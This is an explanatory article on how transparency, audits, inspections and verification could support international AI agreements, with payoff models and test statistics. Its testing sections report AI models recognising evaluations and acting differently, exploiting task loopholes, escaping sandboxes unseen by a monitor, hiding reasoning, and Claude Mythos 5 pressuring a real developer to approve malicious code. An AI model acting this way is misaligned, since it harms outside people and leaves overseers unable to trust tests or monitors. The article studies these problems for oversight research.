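# Transparency, Information-Sharing and Inspection Standards in International AI Governance

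## Why agreements about AI depend on information

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and institutions through which states jointly manage the effects of artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Specialists call the most capable of these at any given time frontier models. The company or institute that trains a model is its developer. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nobody can tell what a model can do just by inspecting its weights, so developers and governments rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

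Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will widely deploy a new frontier model until tests have found that it gives no serious help to people who want to build weapons of mass destruction. What must each government be able to find out about the other?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four parts. Each side must establish that the other's declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the evaluation results are genuine, that all work in the data centres it knows about is accounted for, and that there are no data centres it does not know about. The paper limits this to activity on the scale of thousands of specialised chips running for months. A government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught, so excellent checks on declared models do little good if it can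 easily run a hidden data centre.

Real understandings can fall far short of this. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the point. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Without an agreed text, the two governments have not settled what would count as a breach or how either would discover one.

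Three public bodies do the most relevant official testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, evaluates models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now appears on NIST's page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and develops methods for evaluating them.

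### One safety claim, examined five ways

People use "transparency", "audit" and "verification" almost interchangeably, which causes much confusion. A single example can help distinguish them. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out such help.

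Transparency is disclosure to the public or to anyone affected. Here the company publishes its claim and describes the tests behind it. Anyone can compare that description with what other companies publish, but they still have to take the company's word for the results. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary template, works this way. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* reports that 20 organisations in seven countries have used it to describe how they identify, test for and reduce risks.

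Information-sharing is disclosure to chosen recipients, usually under confidentiality. The company might give UK AISI the actual test questions and the model's answers, which would be unsafe to publish because they might help someone build a weapon. It might also let the institute run its own tests before release, which is known as pre-deployment access. Even thorough testing counts as information-sharing if it depends on the company's consent.

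An audit is an independent assessment of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. An outside firm would check whether the company ran the tests it described and whether the results meet the threshold in the company's own safety policy. The criteria matter as much as the auditor's independence, because even a flawless audit against a lax threshold provides little information about biological weapons risk. AI company leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House in autumn 2026 that include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

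An inspection is an examination by or for a public authority that has a right of access, so a company cannot refuse one without consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). An EU official who used these powers to test a company's model for biological risk would be inspecting it.

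Verification is the process by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Suppose a company claims that its model won't help with a certain dangerous task, and its government has promised a foreign government that no model offering such help will go into wide use. The foreign government has to allow for the possibility that the company and its government are hiding something together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. A published report, a shared test result, an audit or an inspection can each serve as evidence. But an inspection by the company's own government reassures the foreign government only as far as it trusts the inspectors.

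### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating information as the main obstacle to AI agreements has five premises.

1. *Cooperation needs assurance.* A government will give up an advantage only if it has good reason to think its rival is doing the same. Baker and colleagues give the reason in a footnote. If one state alone takes care that its AI systems do not arm terrorists or escape control, it may face the same hazards from other states' systems, with a weaker AI industry of its own. The payoffs worked through below test this premise, and "Channels for sharing reports among developers and governments" looks at how far states get with less assurance.

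2. *Assurance needs evidence.* Promises carry some weight, but a government staking its security on a rival's restraint will want something it can check. Evidence has a price, however. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who hold that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger the state that opens up. "Inspecting and verifying without full disclosure" asks, with arms control as its precedent, how much has to change hands.

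3. *The evidence is hard to extract from models.* Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. "What outside testing can show about an opaque model" tests this premise, including how much depends on the tester's level of access.

4. *Private companies hold the evidence.* Even a telephone line between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies runs into this. The technology analyst Paul Triolo pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents. Four sections bear on the premise: "Companies as the holders and regulators of the information", "Which governments were allowed to test Claude Mythos", "Secrecy law, trade agreements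 and security rules that limit disclosure" and "What developers must tell governments in Europe, the United States and China".

5. *States have no agreed way to check it.* An inspection standard would settle what inspectors examine, with what access, by what method and who they are. Governments start far apart on this. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explained that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, while the idea under discussion in the United States is an independent evaluator placed inside the laboratory during training. The latter is only a proposal. "Why there is no agreed standard for inspecting AI models" and "Who would carry out international inspection" take up this premise.

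If all five premises hold, governments that want binding limits on AI must first build ways to obtain and check information, and until they do, their agreements will stay narrow or vague. The premises that cooperation requires assurance and that assurance requires evidence explain why information is necessary. The others explain why it is scarce. If each state benefited from restraint regardless of what its rivals did, this scarcity would inconvenience regulators but would not prevent agreement.

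### How much assurance is enough

A small example shows precisely why states need assurance. Two states have agreed to a limit, and each privately chooses whether to comply or cheat. The table shows state A's payoffs, and state B's are symmetric.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4 | 0 |
| A cheats | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best when both comply, but a state that complies while the other cheats gets nothing, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B complying. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it complies and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it cheats. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

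A government that is 60 percent sure its rival will comply will cheat (an expected payoff of 2.6 against 2.4), while one with the same aims that is 70 percent sure will comply (2.8 against 2.7). Information alone can therefore lead a state to comply, with no threat of punishment, provided it reassures both sides. State B makes the same calculation about State A, so A can be confident that B will comply only if it has some confidence that B expects A to comply.

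Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) this way because a race risks war, loss of control over the technology and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so even the likely winner should prefer that nobody race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same game, with payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. If mutual racing were worth 2, each side would need only 50% confidence in the other's restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile.

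If the payoff for cheating on a complier rises from 3 to 5, complying is still worth 4*p*, but cheating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater for every probability *p*. Even a state certain that its rival will comply does better by cheating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and information about the rival's intentions doesn't help by itself. The prospect of getting caught can make complying worthwhile. If cheating brings a penalty *F* with probability *d*, a state sure of the other's compliance compares 4 with 5 − *dF*, so the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least 1 to deter cheating. A one-in-four chance of detection then requires a penalty of 4, equal to the payoff from mutual compliance.

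Confidence still has some effect. If a cheating state faces the penalty whatever the other side did, the condition for a state with confidence *p* becomes *dF* ≥ 2 − *p*. A state only two-thirds sure of its rival then needs an expected penalty of at least 4/3.

Detection determines *d*, the chance that a violation is found, but not *F*, the penalty. Baker and colleagues treat the two separately, as does nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. In an agreement between two great powers, the most likely penalty is that the other side stops complying too. Gan models a US–China style pause in which each country receives 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating gains a country 0.7 if it goes unanswered,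 but if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheat's payoff falls by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent.

That is a surprisingly low bar, but 32 percent only ensures that a state gains nothing on average by cheating, and a state that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Detection also has to come in time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that is behind and secretly resumes work can catch up with the frozen leader more quickly the later it starts. In Gan's example, this takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. If the country starts cheating at the end of the first year, an inspector who finds out ten months later is too late. Detection therefore has to get faster as the pause goes on, which raises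 monitoring costs until they exceed the gains from cooperating after about 19 months. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on them much less than the dates do.

Officials rarely state the beliefs that determine which game their governments are in. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that the game depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the advantage of winning. When the fear is great enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does, and cooperation needs no assurance. At lower levels of fear, the states face either a trust dilemma or a race that is the only stable outcome. The race is the dominant case when rivals are nearly level. That is close to the present situation as Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council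 official, described it to a panel that VOA covered, with the United States ahead and China near enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues see only limited room for a moratorium today, though they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same logic to recommend whichever agreement least improves the first defector's odds of winning.

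Anyone designing an agreement would be wise to plan for the possibility that states may gain more by cheating than by cooperating. A system built to detect and respond to cheating also works if states prefer to cooperate when others do, but a system that only exchanges reassurances fails if they would rather cheat.

### Cooperation that needs no checking

One objection is that governments already cooperate on AI, and much of that cooperation involves no checking of rivals. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. At the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said in November that the two sides expect to exchange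 best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

The objection is right about these cases. A state that publishes a better test for dangerous capabilities loses little if its rival ignores the test, and gains if the rival uses it and avoids an accident that would have harmed both. Common technical standards are similar, since a state that departs from them mostly inconveniences itself. Such cooperation can still fail for reasons other than cheating. The *International AI Safety Report* does not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members. The NIST page gives CAISI the task of ensuring US "dominance of international SI standards", which suggests hard bargaining over whose standard prevails.

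Incident warnings depend only partly on inspection. A government benefits from warning a rival that a runaway AI agent is not an attack, so it doesn't need an inspector to make it do so. But a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was no accident or whether one was concealed.

So the claim that cooperation needs assurance should cover only commitments in which a state gives up something a rival could exploit, such as a pause, a cap on training or a condition on release. That may exclude most of what the two leading AI powers will do together soon. The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* ranks crisis communication as the most feasible form of cooperation between them, lists common evaluation methods as another possibility, and predicts no limits on development itself. Even cooperation without verification could matter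 later, because two governments that had agreed on how to test for a dangerous capability would already have settled the method that any inspection of it would use. They would still have to agree on who runs the test and how much access to the company that person gets.

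## What outside testing can show about an opaque model

Suppose two governments have agreed on who runs the test, and one of them sends someone to test the other's model. People who doubt that she can learn much tend to say that AI models are black boxes. They may mean either of two things, and the difference matters a great deal.

### Two meanings of "black box"

A model may be called opaque because nobody fully understands how it works, including the people who made it. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats a truism of the field, that neural networks, the type of program behind these models, are grown like plants rather than built like bridges. Training produces weights that work but no explanation of what they do.

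Or they may mean that the developer won't let the tester look inside the model, so she can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

A model can be opaque because current science can't fully explain how it works, or because someone keeps its details secret. Secrecy is a decision, usually a company's and sometimes a government's, and whoever made it can reverse it. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. Anyone can download the open model Qwen3-32B and examine every number in it, and still be unable to say what it will do with an unfamiliar request. A bank's lending formula, on the other hand, might be a page of arithmetic that any clerk could follow but that the bank never shows to applicants.

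An inspector can learn from looking inside a model even if its own engineers can't explain it. Google argued against one form of inside access in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated. Much of the paper describes what testers with inside access can do without fully understanding what they find.

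### What each level of access allows

The paper distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Run sets of test questions; write attacks by hand or let a program search for them by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Use that information to guide the search for attacks |
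| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Calculate attacks directly; study internal mechanisms; bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own test results, help from its staff | Check the developer's methods; trace faults to the data; aim tests at what the developer missed |

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Gradients measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output, so a tester who has them can work out which changes would move the output toward a chosen result instead of guessing.

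Suppose again that a company says its new model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. A tester with black-box access asks dangerous questions in many phrasings and gets no help. She has established that those phrasings don't work, but she doesn't know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, black-box access does not let her study the parts of a system separately. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, since a thief has no reason to install the filter.

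White-box access would let her answer the question by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, in this case until it stops refusing. If it then gives good instructions, it already had the knowledge. She would learn other things from documents, such as whether the developer had kept dangerous virology papers out of the training data and what its own testers had found. But documents alone don't let her run tests, so they complement the other kinds of access and can't replace them.

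The paper also describes de facto white-box access, in which the tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. By the paper's own tally, this supports every testing technique that full white-box access does. If engineers can build such an arrangement securely, a government need not refuse a foreign tester this depth of access for fear of theft.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum any informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works whatever is inside. The paper adds that testers can easily query a system repeatedly, and that the behavior they see is sure to match its behavior in practice. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be necessary but insufficient. The claim about matching practice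 is less convincing now, because it holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

On this point, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) extends the 2024 scheme. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to get a model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), versions with weaker safeguards, activations, and the ability to fine-tune. If a developer suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested during internal evaluations, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since deeper access would make its own work more valuable, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there. But its case rests on experiments, which can be judged on their merits.

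### What a clean record proves

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 independent trials and the model doesn't fail once. What failure rate can she rule out?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual 95 percent standard rules out any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/3000, or 0.1 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

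If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 100,000 failures a day.

That is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be lower, even zero. But some quite bad models would also be likely to pass every trial. A model that fails 0.02 percent of the time would get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 55 percent of the time, and the public would see 20,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

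Running three million trials is inconvenient for a short question-and-answer test and impractical for the tests that matter most. In December 2026 UK AISI described Zero Energy, a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars and take more than five years if run one after another. For two earlier simulated networks, AISI reported results out of ten attempts. Ten attempts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent.

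The condition that test runs be independent is also hard to meet. Repeating one scenario a hundred times reveals little about how a model behaves in others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often agents cheat by exploiting loopholes in their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. At that rate, an agent that met a hundred such opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. For estimating the share of kinds of situation in which a model goes wrong, the sample size is closer to 25, the number of scenarios, than to the number of runs. The AI Security Institute similarly cautions that its own sabotage tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

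Other users want the model to fail. Someone seeking a weapon recipe will choose his questions deliberately and keep trying if the model refuses. If one phrasing gets through the safeguards 0.1 percent of the time, he has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 attempts, which a program can make for him.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use in the respects that matter. There are two well-documented reasons why they may not.

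### Tests that don't bring out what a model can do

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability by giving it good tools, good instructions and enough time. A test with weak elicitation measures what the model does for an unskilled or impatient user. A model that fails such a test may still succeed for someone who tries harder.

AISI's own tests show how easily outside testing can understate what a model can do. In May 2026 it limited some cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), although it had used up to 100 million in other experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this limit understates the models' abilities, especially those of the newest models, which benefit most from longer runs. In the same round of tests, a newer version of Claude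 Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview only a month earlier, so a tester who certified in April that it could not complete Cooling Tower would have been describing a model that Anthropic was already improving.

With Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. But two conditions made the test easier. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the agents a better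 starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore a floor for what these models can do in that network, but a much less certain guide to what they could do to a real company.

Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may have missed it. This makes international agreements harder to verify, since most of the promises a government would want to check are promises of inability or restraint.

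Testers' access affects what they can measure. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off. Testers limited to the public versions would have spent much of their time measuring the safeguards.

### Models that suspect a test

Weak elicitation is the tester's mistake, and more effort can in principle correct it. The second problem, evaluation awareness, tends to get worse as models improve. It is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and it is harmful only if the model behaves differently as a result.

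AISI now tests directly whether models can tell an evaluation from real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested both this and whether models would sabotage safety research, using four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

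If the thought of a test came up in 96 percent of the 3,000 clean trials, the worst case is that the model always behaves well when it has that thought and never has it in real use. Only the other 4 percent of the trials, or 120, would then be informative about real use. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/120, or 2.5 percent, on the failure rate, which at 100 million uses a day is up to 2.5 million failures a day.

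Outside tests are almost certainly useful even if a model can suspect it is being tested. The model may decide that it isn't in a test, or decide that it is and behave no differently. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, measured the effect of such suspicion in o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. Deleting passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Suspicion therefore cut the misbehaviour by roughly a quarter to a half. A tester who knew this could correct for it by roughly doubling her estimate.

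It is much less clear whether the same holds for the newest models. Anthropic checked transcripts of its automated audits for cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. This measure is closer to what a tester needs than the 96 percent. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction can't be assumed. According to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, OpenAI found that models with higher rates of "metagaming" heeded warnings more often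 in real work than in similar tests.

Reading a model's chain of thought helps to detect when it suspects it is being tested, but can miss most cases. According to Apollo's account of Anthropic's analysis, Mythos Preview stated that it suspected a test in 0.8 percent of cases, while in 6.5 percent its awareness was visible only in its internal activity. AISI's December study suggests that chains of thought may continue to reveal less. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, and the study has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues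 (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the study, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Another experiment in the study resembles testing by someone who can see only what a model does. Researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that this figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. Including those, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

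Bad behaviour can be important evidence even when a model suspects it is being tested, so suspicion doesn't undermine all results equally. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the AISI cyber test it was taking. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the episode in simulation. They found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the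 model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. That seems right, because a model that misbehaves in a suspected test has shown what it will do when it has, or can invent, a reason to think nobody will get hurt.

Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation. A clean record is consistent with both explanations, and more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The experiments that can separate the two explanations, such as editing a model's reasoning or damping the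 internal activity associated with suspicion, require more than black-box access.

### What if researchers learn to read the models?

The first kind of black box may soon open. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The basic unit of a network is a neuron, which responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and that studying neurons one at a time would therefore not work.

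One neuron in an image-recognition model became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes move its response in the opposite direction. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (he counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The blogger thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes these figures, along with Cammarata's statement that he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata left the details on the larger models to a companion paper that had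 not yet appeared.

In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in an early model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, and the doubts are about what counts as a meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". thezvi, who admires the work, warns against comparing 1.7 percent directly with 90 percent. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

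Even if the numbers hold up, a map of 96 percent of a network is much better for finding things than for proving that something isn't there. The claim that a model has no hidden disposition to cheat requires that kind of proof. Nanda also worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning might do something quite different in combination with others, so understanding the pieces doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

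All of these methods require access to the network's internal activity, so a tester who can only type questions into a foreign model cannot use Cammarata's discovery. As the science advances, withholding that access deprives her of more information.

### The comparison with medicines

Another reply is that it doesn't matter much that nobody understands the models. Regulators approve medicines even when nobody knows how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and researchers still argue about how paracetamol does. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about steam engines, which people ran long before they understood the underlying mechanics.

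Drug trials show that testing can be useful even when no one understands how the thing being tested works. A controlled trial measures outcomes, so it can show that a drug works and how often it harms people without explaining why. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the effect could still occur in one patient in a thousand, so drug regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models.

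But a pill does not behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas a model might. Patients and doctors might too, which is why a good drug trial hides from them who is getting the real drug. The equivalent for AI would be a test that the model could not tell apart from real use, and testers have not achieved this if a model raises the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs. Some users also search for the one input that will make a model go wrong, which patients generally do not do with drugs. And the pharmacy sells a pill with the same ingredients as the one in the trial, whereas a developer may change a model within weeks.

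People who compare AI testing to drug testing also tend to forget that a drug regulator can demand trial data and manufacturing records and send inspectors into factories. Regulators can accept drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood because they don't let manufacturers withhold this kind of information, so medicine is a poor precedent for testers who have only black-box access.

### Why opacity is worse between states

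A domestic regulator can do much the same with AI. It can demand a company's documents, question its engineers, watch what happens after release and fine the company for misleading it. A foreign tester has none of these powers unless an agreement grants them, and even an ally can lose access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them.

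An outside tester may also be testing a model that is not the company's most powerful. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some may never reach the market, according to Inc. Russia (2026). A domestic regulator can at least ask a company which other models it is using internally.

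Deliberate deception is also harder to rule out. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaws. Within one country, a company that tried this would risk its own staff reporting it to the regulator, but between rival states, the government might have ordered it. Mythos 5.2 seems to have become alert to tests as a by-product of growing more capable, but a state could cultivate the same alertness on purpose, and the two would look identical from outside. A tester who wanted to reduce that alertness would probably need the developer's tools, and so the other side's cooperation. Even developers face a version of this problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems that evaluated them.

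Opacity also hurts honest governments. A model may pass every test and then, in use, do something the developer's government promised it wouldn't. The developer may be as surprised as anyone, but a foreign government that sees the promise broken has little means of telling whether it was a lie.

The payoff example in the previous section, in which a state complied only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would, can show how much a test loses when a cheating state can pass it. Suppose the state starts out 60 percent sure, and the rival's model then passes a test that honest states pass 95 percent of the time. If a cheating state could pass 80 percent of the time, by training the model to recognise the test or by submitting a different model, the first state's confidence rises only to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.32), or 64 percent, and it still does not comply. If deeper access cut the cheating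 state's chance of passing to 40 percent, the same result would raise confidence to 78 percent, and the first state would comply. These numbers are invented, but the gain comes entirely from making the test harder for a cheating state to pass, and for now it is mostly up to companies whether to grant the access that would do this.

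## Companies as the holders and regulators of the information

Developers decide how much access to give outsiders mostly under rules they wrote themselves. These rules are part of private governance, the rules and checks that companies set and apply to themselves. In frontier AI, private governance consists of safety frameworks, system cards, evaluators invited by the company, and joint commitments. Each gives governments some information but still requires them to take some things on trust.

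### What a government sees

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Governments can read it, but they cannot tell from the text whether the company follows it or how long it will remain in place.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this promise was no longer in the policy when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did set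 capability thresholds for level 4, although the original had also promised detailed warning-sign tests. The company's version history didn't mention the change, but it linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is looser still. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and advises readers to treat it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

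A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the results. It gives governments real findings, sometimes in great detail, but they have to trust that the company ran the right tests and reported the awkward results. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on its models as a whole, including a 186-page edition in August 2026. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

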